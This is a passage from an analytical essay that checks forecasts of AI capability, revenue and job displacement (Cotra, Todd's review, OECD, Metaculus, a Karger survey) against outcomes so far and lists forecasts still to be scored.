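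Cotra's first guess of 24 hours may turn out to be better than her later guess of 100. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, well inside her original range. But they used new and harder tasks, while her guess of 100 hours was for tasks like those in the old set, so the two numbers aren't comparable enough to show which guess was better. The best models could already do nearly all of the old tasks, so the measure may fail before forecasts of time horizons come due.

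### What capability and revenue leave out

Neither Todd's review nor Cotra's is evidence that forecasters have underestimated job losses. A longer time horizon brings forward the date when AI can do software tasks with clear instructions, but the measure doesn't include the cost of checking the work. A firm can also use a more capable agent to do more work with the same staff.

Revenue is a better sign that customers find AI worth buying. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

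But the same revenue could correspond to very different effects on jobs. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so $100 billion in revenue is 0.2% of their pay. METR's records suggest that, for tasks near the limit of an agent's ability, the agent costs 3% of what a person would charge. If customers bought all their work at that ratio, the same work done by people would cost $3.3 trillion, or nearly 7% of world pay. If customers mostly bought work that they would never have paid a person to do, the revenue would reflect hardly any displacement of workers.

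In the forecast from Todd's review that concerns the workplace more directly, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, which is a large miss in proportion, but it measures how often AI helps with tasks, not how often it replaces workers. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he notes that none have appeared. Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities were therefore about right about its effects on total employment, at least over 18 months.

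### A small and selected record

The forecasts with some kind of result can be grouped by what they predicted and how:

| Forecast | What it predicted | Method | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 47% of US jobs | Capability | Expert labels applied to occupations | Open until about 2033 |
| OECD ranking of occupations by risk | Capability | Expert labels applied to workers' tasks | Riskier half of occupations grew more slowly, but still grew |
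| Hinton on radiologists | Capability and displacement | Personal judgment | Displacement forecast missed |
| US employment projections | Number of jobs | Largely past staffing patterns | Direction often right, change too small |
| Survey on FrontierMath for 2025 | Capability | Median of many judgments | Almost exactly right |
| Superforecasters on AI revenue | Revenue | Median of many judgments | Too low |
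| Cotra, January 2026 | Capability | Trend extrapolation and judgment | Too low by her own account, but still open |

Experts in the table who judged what machines could do had some success at ranking occupations and, over a year or so, at predicting benchmark scores. Nobody in the table predicted the size of a change in employment well. None of these forecasters predicted a break-even date, and none used a model of the whole economy like GATE or added up the cost of actual deployments. The table can't show which of these two methods predicts better, because neither has yet produced an AI forecast with a deadline that has passed.

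Seven forecasts are a small sample, and not a random one, since each either became famous or was revisited by its own author. A different selection can reverse the conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had come due by August 2026, and the only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. These results suggest that people exaggerate AI progress, whereas Todd's suggest that they underestimate it. They can both be right, because the Ledger includes only bold predictions, while Todd drew largely on surveys, where most people give cautious answers.

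The forecasts also overlap. The 47%, the 9% and the OECD's ranking all depend on the same 70 labels, and most of Todd's examples come from one period of unusually fast progress.

### Predictions still to be scored

Some forecasts that have not yet resolved are precise enough to be much better tests. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The groups largely agreed about the technology. Economists gave a 61% chance of at least moderate progress by 2030, AI experts 62% and superforecasters 55%. Moderate progress means AI that can, for example, complete coding tasks that take a person five days.

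Yet the economists expected the US economy to stay close to its usual path. Without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, they forecast growth of about 2.5% a year to 2050 and a fall in labor force participation from 62.6% in 2025 to 58% in 2050. The Congressional Budget Office projects 62.2% participation in 2050. Many of the economists pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity.

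They gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 outperforms every software engineer and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that case they expected growth of 3.5% a year and participation of 59.1% in 2030. Their 80% ranges for 2050 were wide, at 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation. These forecasts can be scored only if progress is that rapid. Scoring them would then directly test the top-down models, because GATE's default settings give far faster growth, though even its developers doubt those figures.

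Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* asks about employment itself. Anyone can take part, and five professional forecasters with strong records also have to explain their reasoning. The current median forecasts for total US employment, compared with 2025, are below, next to a rough baseline that spreads the official projection of 3% growth over ten years evenly:

| Year | Metaculus median | Official projection, spread evenly |
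|---|---|---|
| 2027 | +1% | +0.6% |
| 2030 | −0.5% | +1.5% |
| 2035 | −4% | +3% |

The 2027 result will provide almost no evidence about AI, since the forecast is slightly above the baseline. In 2030, an ordinary recession could account for the two-point gap. Only the 2035 forecast differs enough from the baseline to be a serious test, and its result will come too late to help anyone planning for the next few years. To separate the effect of AI from the business cycle, Metaculus also asks what employment will be if the economy keeps growing, and what it will be if AI stops improving.

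One forecaster uses photographic process workers as a benchmark for how fast a job can disappear. Their number in the US fell by half between 2010 and 2015, or about 13% a year, as digital cameras made film processing nearly obsolete. Forecasts of faster displacement would need a good reason why employers will adopt AI agents more quickly than they adopted digital photography.

Predictions for single occupations should give clearer results than those for the national total. The Metaculus forecasters expect large reductions in employment for lawyers, software developers and sales representatives by 2035, in line with most measures of exposure to AI. They disagree with those measures about teachers and warehouse workers. They expect parents and schools to keep teachers, despite their high exposure ratings, and robots to start replacing warehouse workers, who rate as barely exposed. If schools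 keep most of their teachers and warehouses cut staff, forecasts of employers' decisions will have been more accurate for these occupations than ratings of AI's capabilities.
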